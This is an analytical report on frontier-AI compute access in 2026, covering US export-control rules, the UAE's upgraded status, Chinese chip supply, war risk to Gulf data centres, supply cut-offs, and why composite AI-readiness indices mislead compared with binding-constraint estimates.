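BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinding the diffusion rule and removing its tiers from US regulations. By then the United States had given one former Tier 2 country, the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced chips without licences. The new rule tightened access for five others, including Singapore and Malaysia, by requiring licences for most buyers there. Relations with the United States still determine much of a country's access to chips, but most usual measures of political alignment would not have predicted these changes.

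### Measures of alignment

Analysts have at least five ways to measure how closely a government is aligned with the United States.

| Measure | What it records | A country it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty alliances | Defence commitments | Poland, a NATO member in Tier 2 |
| UN voting | How often two governments vote the same way in the General Assembly | Israel, a close match with the United States but in Tier 2 |
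| Export-control regimes | Promises to control sensitive goods | The Emirates, outside the main regime in 2025 but in the most trusted US export group in 2026 |
| US-led groups such as Pax Silica | Declared cooperation on AI supply chains | Singapore, which signed in December 2025 and came under licensing 11 months later |
| Licences and export status | What the United States allows now | Any country whose status is about to change |

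Alliances and UN votes are easy to look up for nearly every country. They also change slowly, which makes them useful for a rough guess about a country's future access to chips. For example, a US ally is unlikely to come under a US arms embargo in the next two years. But most UN votes concern other subjects, such as disarmament, human rights and the Middle East, and a defence treaty is weak evidence of where a chip might go after delivery.

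Membership of an export-control regime is more relevant. In the best-known regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments agree on lists of goods to control. Membership shows what a government has promised, but a country can join without enough inspectors to enforce the lists.

Pax Silica is a US-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI. To support this kind of cooperation, the State Department launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Singapore's case shows that signing the declaration does not guarantee easy access to chips.

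Licences and export status are the most accurate measure of a state's present access to chips because they constitute that access. They give little warning of a change in access because they change at the same time.

BIS said it introduced the new licences because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which none of the five indicators measures. A better indicator of that risk would be the share of a country's data centre capacity that serves Chinese companies. It would have pointed to Malaysia early, since CSIS noted that much of the country's planned capacity was for companies such as ByteDance.

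### Licensing rules at the end of 2026

US export regulations sort countries into lettered groups that are much older than the tiers. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. A:5 contains trusted partners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule restores the earlier licence requirements for the three D groups.

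| Destination or customer | Rule for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including Poland and Switzerland | No licence on grounds of destination |
| Emirati government and approved companies | No licence since July 2026 |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Licence, except for US-based companies if the seller reports the sale |
| Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Licence |
| Data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | Licence, decided case by case |

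The measure in the last row closes a gap in the export controls. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the controls did not cover renting out computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

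The new limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is far below frontier scale. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, and it covers chips that were already abroad. Data centres with existing Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

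At DayOne's Nusajaya site, which had 280,000 H100-equivalents in January, 760 H100s would be 0.3% of the total. If Chinese tenants have to leave such a site, the chips stay in Malaysia and counts of installed accelerators don't change, but the owner needs new customers. China would lose more, because its companies rent an estimated third or more of their computing power abroad, according to ChinaTalk. How much of this they lose depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many of the chips run recommender systems.

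The exemption for US-based companies will affect who owns new chips in the five countries. An American cloud provider can still bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company has to apply for one. The number of chips in Malaysia could keep growing while the share owned by Malaysian companies shrinks.

China may still be able to buy some American chips, although it is in the embargoed group. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to sell certain chips there. Under its conditions, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The sales must not divert factory capacity from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen its remote users. China would rank near the bottom by political alignment,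 but this policy could allow it more American chips than most friendly countries would ever buy.

These rules could change soon. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries to the list of five after consulting another senior official. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face penalties ranging from import restrictions to a lower export status. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS's past criteria may therefore be a weaker guide to future decisions than they once were.

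### The AI exports programme

The Trump administration also promotes chip exports. A July 2025 executive order created a programme for selling American AI abroad in packages that combine hardware, models, applications and security. Companies with approved packages can receive government finance, faster licences and diplomatic help. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes the gateway that the Commerce Department runs for these exports. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use instead of AI.

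The department had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reports that in November the department chose the first 33 packages and said companies could apply from 30 November for help with specific deals. The programme is therefore too new to have added chips anywhere.

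The AI exports programme has limited money. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the two likely lenders have about $305 billion over six years for everything they finance, including energy and transport. American hyperscalers were expected to invest more than twice that amount in AI in 2026 alone. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, a country's place in the programme would reflect existing commercial interest and add little to a forecast already based on it.

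The programme can also conflict with the licensing rules. IFP recommended giving priority to markets where American and Chinese companies compete, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. In November BIS put Brazil and Indonesia on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion. There is a reason for each policy, since a country that deals with both powers is a valuable customer but also a place from which chips might reach China. An analyst who looked at only one policy would misjudge either country's access.

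### How fast the Emirates' status changed

In January 2025 the diffusion rule put the United Arab Emirates in Tier 2. In July 2026 the United States exempted the Emirati government and approved companies from licence requirements for advanced chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the approved companies include G42, which owns Stargate UAE, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. Ata, in *Major US boost for UAE*, describes the Emirates as the first Arab country in group A:5.

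The change took 18 months, less time than Carnegie estimates the Emirates need to build a large data centre. It also required extensive diplomacy. IFP says the US government spent a year on intensive talks about AI before President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025. IFP doubts that officials could do the same for dozens of countries.

The Commerce Department justified the new status by citing the Emirates' decades of cooperation against Iran and their help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited trade and over $1 trillion of Emirati investments in the United States. *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs, 2026) also emphasises the defence relationship. Trade and investment figures were available in January 2025, but the war had not yet started, so the Emirates' conduct in it could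 not have been assessed.

Saudi Arabia, another wealthy Gulf monarchy, also began in Tier 2. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Measured by TPP, that is about 135,000 H100s, far above the rule's three-year cap for a Tier 2 country. Eight months later the Emirates were in A:5 and Saudi Arabia was not, although the two countries differed little in their alliances and UN votes.

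According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models without warning when the United States restricted them in June 2026. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restrictions applied to models rather than chips, which an importer keeps after delivery, but they show that an alliance did not protect users who depended on an American company's service.

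A composite score updated once a year would not have reflected the June restrictions and would have been badly out of date for the Emirates. A forecast should therefore give the date of a country's export status and estimate the country's capacity with and without continued access to chips.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

A country that loses access to American chips might turn to China, the only other country with a broad AI supply chain of its own. ChinaTalk's median estimates imply that China had about 900,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips in early 2026, most from Huawei. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of that total. China's government could therefore choose to supply another country with enough chips for a run at the low end of the frontier.

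Chinese companies have shown little sign of having chips to spare. They use smuggled chips and rent many more abroad, which they would have less reason to do if they had plenty of good chips at home. The November rule could increase the pressure on domestic supply. It restricts renting abroad, and it gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip for a designer in a restricted country does not need a licence, so Chinese designers will probably have to rely more on Chinese factories.

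The buyer would also need more electricity. 32,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 67 MW at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, compared with 26 MW at Abilene's efficiency. The extra 41 MW is a minor problem for a country with a strong grid, but the gap would be about 400 MW for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

IFP expects China to compete abroad by bundling modest numbers of chips with other technology. These bundles could be enough for a government that wants to run finished models, and they could gradually build up a country's stock of chips. They are much less likely to produce a frontier-scale cluster within two years.

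For a state outside an agreement on frontier AI, access to chips would depend most on whether China had joined. If China had joined, the state could lose access to both American and Chinese chips at once. Otherwise, China would have to decide whether to sell the state chips that Chinese companies also wanted.

### War risk in the Gulf

Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Any assessment of access to chips should include physical security, because a drone strike on a data centre can make legally imported accelerators useless. Destroying the substation or the cooling equipment could also stop a training run, even if the chips were undamaged.

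Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their model of data centre returns to estimate how the war might affect investment in the Emirates. They kept the same 100 MW site and changed three assumptions.

| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
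| Value of the site compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged war, the Emirates fall from first place to sixth out of ten. A six-month delay reduces the value of the American site by about 3.5%, and a one-year delay reduces it by about 5.4%. If delay has a similar effect in the Emirates, it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the loss in value there in the short war and half in the prolonged one.

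The insurance assumptions look optimistic. In their worse scenario, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a premium of 1% of the whole site's cost. But by one estimate they cite, war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million for $100 million of cover after the fighting began, which is 5% of the insured value and 19 times the earlier price. An owner could insure only part of a site, but the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would cost about $7.6 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. At the quoted price, a premium of 1% of that ($76 million) would buy about $1.5 billion of cover, a fifth of the cost. The price may have fallen since, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe all their war estimates as highly uncertain.

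Their paper mentions other costs that are hard to model. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive, and some developers changed their rules on working in person. Skilled workers may demand extra pay to work in the region.

Expected returns also don't fully capture this risk. An investor can weigh an average loss of 7.8% of value against other sites, but a state that wanted to complete one training run would care about the chance that its only large cluster survived for three months. Spreading the chips over several sites, as the Emirates may do with their planned 5 GW campus, improves the chance that some survive but makes it harder to use them all in one run.

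The war improved the Emirates' political access to chips but made their territory a riskier place to put them. An index that combined access and risk into one figure might have shown no change.

### What a state keeps after a supply cut-off

If a state stays outside an agreement on frontier AI, and the members stop selling it accelerators and withdraw their companies, its remaining capacity depends on the difference between what its own companies do and what happens on its soil.

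*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, distinguishes between headquarters-linked and territorial positions in the AI supply chain for 47 countries and territories. It divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity. A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if one of its companies supplies that element, even if production takes place abroad. It has a territorial position if the work happens inside its borders, whoever owns the business. Switzerland has nine headquarters-linked positions and one territorial position, while Vietnam has one headquarters-linked position and four territorial ones, including chip assembly and testing.

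Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position proves that the government is in control. A cut-off would also weaken the two differently. A company headquartered in Switzerland has to obey Swiss law, but its factories may be in countries that have joined the agreement. A chip-testing plant in Vietnam would stay there but might soon run out of foreign chips to test. The same reasoning applies to computing.

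| Asset | After a cut-off |
|---|---|
| Chips at home that a domestic company owns and operates | The state keeps them, as long as it can maintain them |
| Chips at home that a foreign company owns or operates | The state has to seize them and replace the foreign staff |
| Chips rented abroad | The state loses them |
| Buildings and power plants | The state keeps them, but may depend on imported fuel and parts |
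| Factories that a domestic company owns abroad | The state probably loses their output |

Two countries with 50,000 H100s each could have very different degrees of control over them if one had bought its chips and the other hosted an American cloud region. IFP recommends that the United States export cloud services to countries that are not close allies, because an American operator can see who uses the chips and can withdraw access. The United States loses that control once chips sold directly cross the border.

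G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so the Emirates would have a legal claim to them if OpenAI left. In Malaysia, the November rule favours American owners, so the chips that arrive from now on may be the hardest for the country to keep running if their owners left. Neither country has shown that its own engineers could operate a large cluster without help.

Spare parts would become a problem sooner than chips. A cluster of 32,000 accelerators might have about 18 failures a day. Many of these need only a cheap replacement part, but without deliveries, the lack of that part can put an expensive server out of use. Engineers could take parts from some servers to keep others running, so the cluster would shrink gradually instead of stopping. The stock of spare cables, power supplies and network switches would be a useful indicator, but no public dataset records it.

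Governments do not seem to plan for this. In the 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov reviewed, four familiar elements account for about a third of all mentions: public investment, standards, rules on hosting and data, and national datasets. A third of the 137 elements do not appear in any of the documents.

Domestic production could in principle replace chips that wear out, but hardly any country has it. Liu and Turobov find that only the United States and China hold several positions in most or all layers of the supply chain. Vietnam's testing plants could not make an accelerator, and even Taiwan's chip factories rely on foreign equipment. The number of positions is also a poor measure of this capacity, because a country gets one position for an element whether it has one small supplier or many large ones.

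Companies typically replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but many of the replaced chips still work. A government that could not buy newer chips would keep its old ones running, so a cut-off would not necessarily leave the state without computing by about 2032.

### A fixed stock and a moving frontier

A simple example shows what a cut-off does over time. It makes these assumptions:

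- **Stock:** the state has 100,000 H100-equivalents that can work together, and permanently loses 5% of them each year.
- **Frontier:** the largest site in the world starts at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 2, and doubles every ten months.
- **Target:** the state wants a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods.
- **Methods:** each year, better methods reduce the compute needed for that model to a third.

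The record for computing has actually doubled every seven months, so the example favors the state. The last assumption is illustrative, and it requires the state to learn the new methods from publications or its own research.

| Years after the cut-off | Working stock | Share of the largest site | Days to train the target model | Days with no new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 6.8% | 289 | 289 |
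| 1 | 95,000 | 2.8% | 102 | 305 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 1.2% | 36 | 321 |
| 3 | 86,000 | 0.5% | 12 | 338 |

The state's share relative to the leading companies falls by more than 90% in three years. With a seven-month doubling time, it would fall to under 0.2%. Yet over the same three years, the time the state needs to train the target model drops from more than nine months to less than two weeks.

The general formula for the target model is:

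```
days after t years = days at the start / (g × (1 − d))^t
```

The training time falls whenever g × (1 − d) is greater than one, where g is the factor by which methods improve each year and d is the share of chips lost each year. If each year the state lost 20% of its chips and methods only doubled in efficiency, training would still take 71 days by the third year. With the same chip losses and no improvement in methods, the time would rise to 565 days.

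The result depends much more on methods than on spare parts, and the state might not learn the best methods. Its engineers might also waste months on failed runs, which the example leaves out. However, starting from an open-weight model would save much of the training.

A smaller stock only delays the outcome. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, training the target model would take nearly eight years at the start, but about four months after three years of improving methods. A cut-off would therefore be effective at keeping a state from competing with the leading companies. But to keep it from reaching a fixed level of capability, the members of an agreement would have to act while its stock was still small, or also slow the spread of better methods.

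## Combining indicators into a single ranking

Whether a country can host frontier training depends on several inputs, so governments and analysts often want one number that takes account of them all. A composite index provides one by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Different methods can put different countries first, even when everybody agrees on the data.

### From indicators to a score

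Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool shows how such an index works, because its makers published the formulas and weights for the 2024 edition. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe five steps:

1. Choose indicators. The team chose 42, ranging from patents and investment to internet speed and social media posts about AI.
2. Fill gaps. A country with no figure for an indicator gets the median of all the countries.
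3. Rescale. Each indicator becomes a score from 0 to 100.
4. Weight. Four senior team members each rated the importance of the indicators from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median rating.
5. Combine. The tool takes a weighted average within each of eight groups of indicators, called pillars, and then a weighted average of the pillars.

The formula for the third step is:

```
score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)
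```

Filling gaps with the median gives a state that hides its computing the score of a middling country. Six countries, among them Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, fell short of the team's standard for data coverage, but the team included them because of their strategic importance.

Rescaling makes every country's score depend on the leader's figure. In 2023, private AI investment was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, so China would score at most 12 out of 100. Etzioni's *AI's annual physical surfaces one big surprise* reports that the American figure had reached $285.9 billion by 2025, 23 times China's. This implies that Chinese investment had grown by about 60%, to $12.4 billion, yet China's score would have fallen to about 4. A rescaled score shows where a country stands between the weakest and the strongest, not whether it has enough of any resource for a training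 run.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Nearly all published indices use an average, but there are at least two alternatives. In these formulas the weights add up to one:

```
weighted average        = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + wn × xn
weighted geometric mean = x1^w1 × x2^w2 × ... × xn^wn
minimum                 = smallest of (supply / requirement) across the inputs
```

Suppose two states want to host the same training run. Each score is the share of the requirement the state can meet, and the five inputs have equal weight.

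| | Power | Chips | Capital | Talent | Alignment | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| State B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

State A leads on the average, and State B leads on the other two measures. The calculations for State A are:

```
average        = (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.66
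geometric mean = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9)^(1/5) = 0.52
minimum        = 0.1 (chips)
```

The three methods also imply different priorities for State A. Under the average, raising power from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.02 to the score, as does raising chips from 0.1 to 0.2. Under the geometric mean, the power increase brings the score to 0.53 and the chip increase brings it to 0.59. Under the minimum, only the chip increase changes the score, doubling it.

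### When one input can replace another

An average treats inputs as interchangeable at a fixed rate, but a training run needs them in roughly fixed proportions. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days takes about 320,000 H100s and 450 MW. A state with 900 MW and 32,000 H100s has twice the power it needs but a tenth of the chips. The extra power can't make up for the missing chips, so the run would take about 900 days. The minimum of the two ratios, 0.1, correctly gives the run's speed as a fraction of the target, while their average, 1.05, suggests that the state is ready.

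Some inputs can replace others within limits:

- **Money for time:** a developer can buy gas engines instead of waiting for a grid connection.
- **Time for chips:** a government that accepts a one-year run needs about a quarter of the chips for a 90-day run.
- **Electricity for chip quality:** a site with less efficient chips can do the same work if it has more power.
- **Methods for computing:** better training methods reduce the chips and the power together.

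Money can also make up for a lack of chips, but only if someone is willing to sell them. An analyst can account for this by adding substitutes together before taking the minimum. For example, grid power and the on-site power a state could install in time belong in one total.

Political alignment is a different kind of indicator. It affects how many chips a state will be able to import later, but a training run does not consume it. If State A's allies sold it enough chips and their companies sent engineers, both of its low scores could rise to 0.9, and it would overtake State B on every measure. This is the best argument for the average, which gives some credit for strengths that a state can't yet use. But State A would have the same average of 0.66 if its chip shortage were permanent.

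The minimum has weaknesses too. It depends entirely on one measurement, and published estimates of a country's chips can differ by a factor of three. It also does not distinguish a state with one shortage from a state with five. The geometric mean is a compromise, but it works badly with Stanford's rescaling, which gives the last country on each indicator a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so a country that came last for internet speed would score zero overall no matter how many chips it had.

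### What the published indices measure

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts AI indexes into two categories, with some belonging to both. One covers the development and adoption of AI, and the other covers governance, ethics and democratic values. Capacity to host training is at most a small part of either. Five well-known indices have these designs:

| Index | Purpose | Indicators | Place of computing |
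|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Index (February 2026) | Assess how OECD members carry out the OECD's recommendation on AI | 28 | Part of one of five policy areas |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (November 2025) | Compare the activity, development and impact of AI in 36 countries | 23 | 8.8% for supercomputers in the 2024 edition |
| Global AI Index (latest edition) | Compare the AI capability of 93 countries | 108 | Part of one of seven sub-pillars |
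| Government AI Readiness Index (2025) | Assess whether 195 governments can use AI to benefit the public | 69 | Part of one of six pillars |
| Global AI Innovation Index (2026) | Compare AI innovation in 46 countries | 41 | Includes the size of the computing stock |

The OECD (2026) built its index around five policies it recommends to governments: investment in research, an inclusive environment for AI, sound regulation, training for workers and international cooperation. The index is useful for checking whether a member follows this advice. It covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

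Stanford's 2024 edition gave infrastructure 17% of the total weight. About half of that went to two measures from the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, which made up 8.8% of the total score. The rest went to internet speed and exports of semiconductor parts. A country's combined supercomputer performance counted for 4.6% of the total score, and simply having a national AI strategy counted for 4.4%. Users can change the weights, but no choice of weights would make the index measure hosting capacity, because it has no data on electricity or AI data centres.

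Fattorini and colleagues say they gave infrastructure a lower weight because they lacked data centre measures. The data were hard to find. An earlier OECD report, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, found that no country had data on its own AI computing capacity.

The Global AI Index began at Tortoise Media and now belongs to The Observer. Taiwan News reports that its three pillars are implementation, innovation and investment, with infrastructure as one part of implementation. WITSA (2026), a technology industry association, publishes an unrelated Global AI Index 2026, which scores 105 economies on seven pillars.

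Oxford Insights, a consultancy, produces the Government AI Readiness Index. According to Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, the index's infrastructure pillar measures whether a government can rely on having enough computing over the long term to develop and use AI. A government could meet this standard with a few thousand accelerators. Another pillar, policy capacity, measures how well a government can design and carry out AI policies. Egypt, Serbia, Australia and the United Kingdom all scored 100 on it, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*.

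### Where the rankings disagree

The full top tens of two indices have eight countries in common, but often in different places:

| Place | Stanford, 2024 edition | Global AI Index, latest edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China |
| 3 | United Kingdom | Singapore |
| 4 | India | United Kingdom |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates | South Korea |
| 6 | France | France |
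| 7 | South Korea | Israel |
| 8 | Germany | Canada |
| 9 | Japan | Germany |
| 10 | Singapore | United Arab Emirates |

The top five in Stanford's 2025 edition were the United States, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China*. India ranks below 16th in the Global AI Index. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reports that Oxford Insights' index ranks China sixth, Singapore seventh, South Korea eighth and Japan 14th. Malaysia is 37th, although it had a site with 280,000 H100-equivalents a month after the index came out. That rank would be a serious error in an index of hosting capacity, but Oxford Insights set out to measure government AI readiness.

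Some indices rank countries in the same order but show different gaps between their scores. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China publishes the Global AI Innovation Index with Peking University. Its 2026 edition gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. The 2025 edition of Stanford's index gives the United States 78.60 and China 36.95. The American lead is therefore about 18 points in the first index and about 42 in the second.

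The American score is 1.3 times China's in the Chinese index and 2.1 times in Stanford's, but the American lead in computing power was roughly five- to eightfold in the March 2025 cluster dataset. The Chinese institute acknowledges that China still has less high-performance computing. It reports that the gap in total scores shrank by about four points in two years, helped by patents per person, influential models and open-source projects. China could have made those gains even as the American lead in chips grew.

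In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) measured how closely seven indexes agree. The average correlation between pairs is 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation is 0.93 between the Oxford Insights index and an IMF index of preparedness for AI, and 0.88 between the Stanford tool and the Global AI Index, but only 0.05 between the Global AI Index and the OECD's older index of digital development. India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart, China's are 31 apart and the United States' are four apart.

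The indexes disagree partly because they cover different numbers of countries. Stanford ranks only 36, so no country can place lower than 36th, while Oxford Insights ranked more than 180. But the indexes also disagree where they are meant to measure the same thing. Levy Yeyati compared the innovation and research scores in six of them and found an average correlation of 0.58. Agreement does not prove accuracy either, because two indexes that both give weight to research and private investment will produce similar rankings even if neither measures hosting capacity.

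Ranking countries by adoption can nearly reverse the order. Etzioni reports that 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI tools in the second half of 2025, the highest share of any country covered. The United States was 24th with 28%. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece with its own index of the whole AI economy, ranks China first and the United States tenth, although it describes the United States as dominant in frontier AI and computing.

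### Population, duplicates and old data

Dividing by population favours small, rich countries. In the per-person version of Stanford's 2024 ranking, Luxembourg came first with 46.84 points, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29. The Korea Times (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI patents, with 14.31 granted per 100,000 people in South Korea and 12.25 in Luxembourg, compared with 6.95 in China and 4.68 in the United States. As with counts of researchers, totals are more relevant to hosting, because the number of chips a training run needs doesn't depend on the host country's population.

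Population can also affect a ranking that is described as using totals. On Stanford's measure of economic competitiveness, Luxembourg scored 26.25 and came third, just behind China with 27.09. Several of the indicators behind that score are rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills. The Global AI Index is clearer because, according to SecurityInformed, it separates scale, a country's total AI capacity, from intensity, which takes account of population and the size of the economy.

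A ranking can count the same strength several times if its indicators are correlated. The 2024 edition of Stanford's ranking used journal papers, journal citations, conference papers and conference citations, which together made up nearly 12% of the total score, more than the share for supercomputers. The team gave the responsible AI pillar a low weight because it might overlap with research.

Duplicate indicators can change how the two invented states rank on their average scores. If an analyst adds a second measure of capital on which State A again scores 0.9, its average rises from 0.66 to 0.70 without any new information. If the analyst instead adds a second measure of chips, on which State A again scores 0.1, its average falls to 0.57 and State B ranks first. State A's minimum score is the same in both cases, because a duplicate only repeats a score the state already has.

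Two indicators that measure the same input are a problem in a combined ranking, but correlation alone is not a reason to drop an indicator. Rich countries tend to have more chips, for example, but a state needs both money and chips.

Old data are a particular problem for computing. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) came out in November 2025 and used data up to 2024. Since the end of 2024, the record for computing at one site has grown roughly tenfold, and Malaysia's Nusajaya site grew about eightfold in the first 13 months of that period. Patent totals and degree courses change more slowly, so an index can be badly out of date on chips even if its research data are reasonably current.

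### Testing whether a ranking is stable

The standard guide to combining indicators is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. As Fattorini and colleagues summarise it, its advice is to have a coherent theory of what the index measures, select and transform data carefully, and check that the results are robust. To test robustness, or sensitivity, the analyst changes the weights, the formula or the treatment of missing data and sees how far each country moves in the ranking.

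State A's lead on the average is fragile and disappears if chips have more than 29% of the weight and the other four inputs share the rest equally. On the geometric mean, State A leads only if chips have less than 13%. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, State A leads in 70% of cases on the average and 40% on the geometric mean. It never leads on the minimum, which has no weights. The choice of formula therefore matters at least as much as the choice of weights, although Stanford's tool lets users change only the weights.

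Small changes in a published score can also move a country several places. In Stanford's 2024 edition, only nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. India was fourth with 25.54 points, and would have been sixth if it had lost the full 4.4 points available for a national AI strategy. Egypt rose from 65th to 51st in Oxford Insights' index, although its score increased by only 1.9 points. Oxford Insights also changed its method between the two rankings, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects anything Egypt did.

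Stanford also revised its method. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the 2025 edition cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23 and that India rose from seventh to third. But India was fourth in the 2024 edition. Stanford most likely recalculated the earlier year with the new indicators. If so, the change of method lowered India's rank for that year from fourth to seventh.

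Unstable rankings cause practical problems because governments respond to them. Levy Yeyati warns that countries "invest for the index", for instance by publishing strategies or pursuing patents. Levy Yeyati proposes replacing the single ranking with a set of common foundations, separate modules for different goals and a measure of how well a country adapts. The modules cover innovation, growth, social resilience and development, so hosting frontier training would need its own module.

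### Reporting the binding constraint

For hosting, an analyst can skip the combined score and answer two questions about each state: which input is holding it back, and how many months would it need to reach a stated capacity? The input that takes longest is the binding constraint. Where the work on different inputs can go on at the same time:

```
months to capacity = longest of the months needed for chips, power, buildings and staff
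```

If one task has to wait for another, the analyst adds their times together before making the comparison. The months for chips should include the time needed to raise money and obtain export licences.

Suppose a state needs 30 months for a grid connection, 18 for a building, 12 for chips and 6 for staff. If it works on all four at once, it needs 30 months in total, and getting the chips sooner would not help. If it bought gas engines and had power in 12 months, it would still have to wait 18 months for the building. The engines would therefore save 12 months overall, although they cut the wait for power by 18. An average of the four times would not show that getting power in less than 18 months saves no more time.

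Uncertainty makes the total wait longer than the individual estimates suggest. If power and chips are each equally likely to take 12 or 24 months, independently, each takes 18 months on average. But the state needs both, and the chance that at least one takes 24 months is three in four, so the average total wait is 21 months. Estimates should therefore include ranges.

The table applies the method to a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, which requires 32,000 H100-equivalents at one site. It uses the latest known figures for each country as of early December 2026.

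| State | Binding constraint now | Months to capacity | Main constraint after a supply cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | None | 0 | Engineers and spare parts |
| China | None | 0 | None at this size |
| United Arab Emirates | Completion of Stargate UAE's first phase | Under 1, if it opens in December | Engineers and spare parts |
| South Korea | Power and construction | About 40 for a new 100 MW site | Chips |

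South Korea ranks far above Malaysia in Oxford Insights' index, but it would need an estimated 40 months to build what Malaysia already has, according to Carnegie's ranking of ten countries. That estimate would be too long if a Korean project were already well advanced, or if an existing campus had a large cluster that outsiders don't know about.

The answers change with the target. If the target is 320,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, none of the four has a known site large enough. China has several times that many chips in total, so it would need to bring enough of them together and power them. Malaysia would need more chips, and most buyers there now need an American licence. A useful entry for Malaysia would therefore give separate estimates with and without a licence.

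This method takes much more work than an index, because an analyst has to investigate permits, power contracts and chip orders in each country. That would be impractical for all 195 countries in Oxford Insights' ranking. Many of the estimates would also be uncertain, as Carnegie's are for countries other than the United States. But an error in such an estimate is easy to find later by checking whether the site opened on time, whereas no event could show that an index score of 36.95 was wrong.

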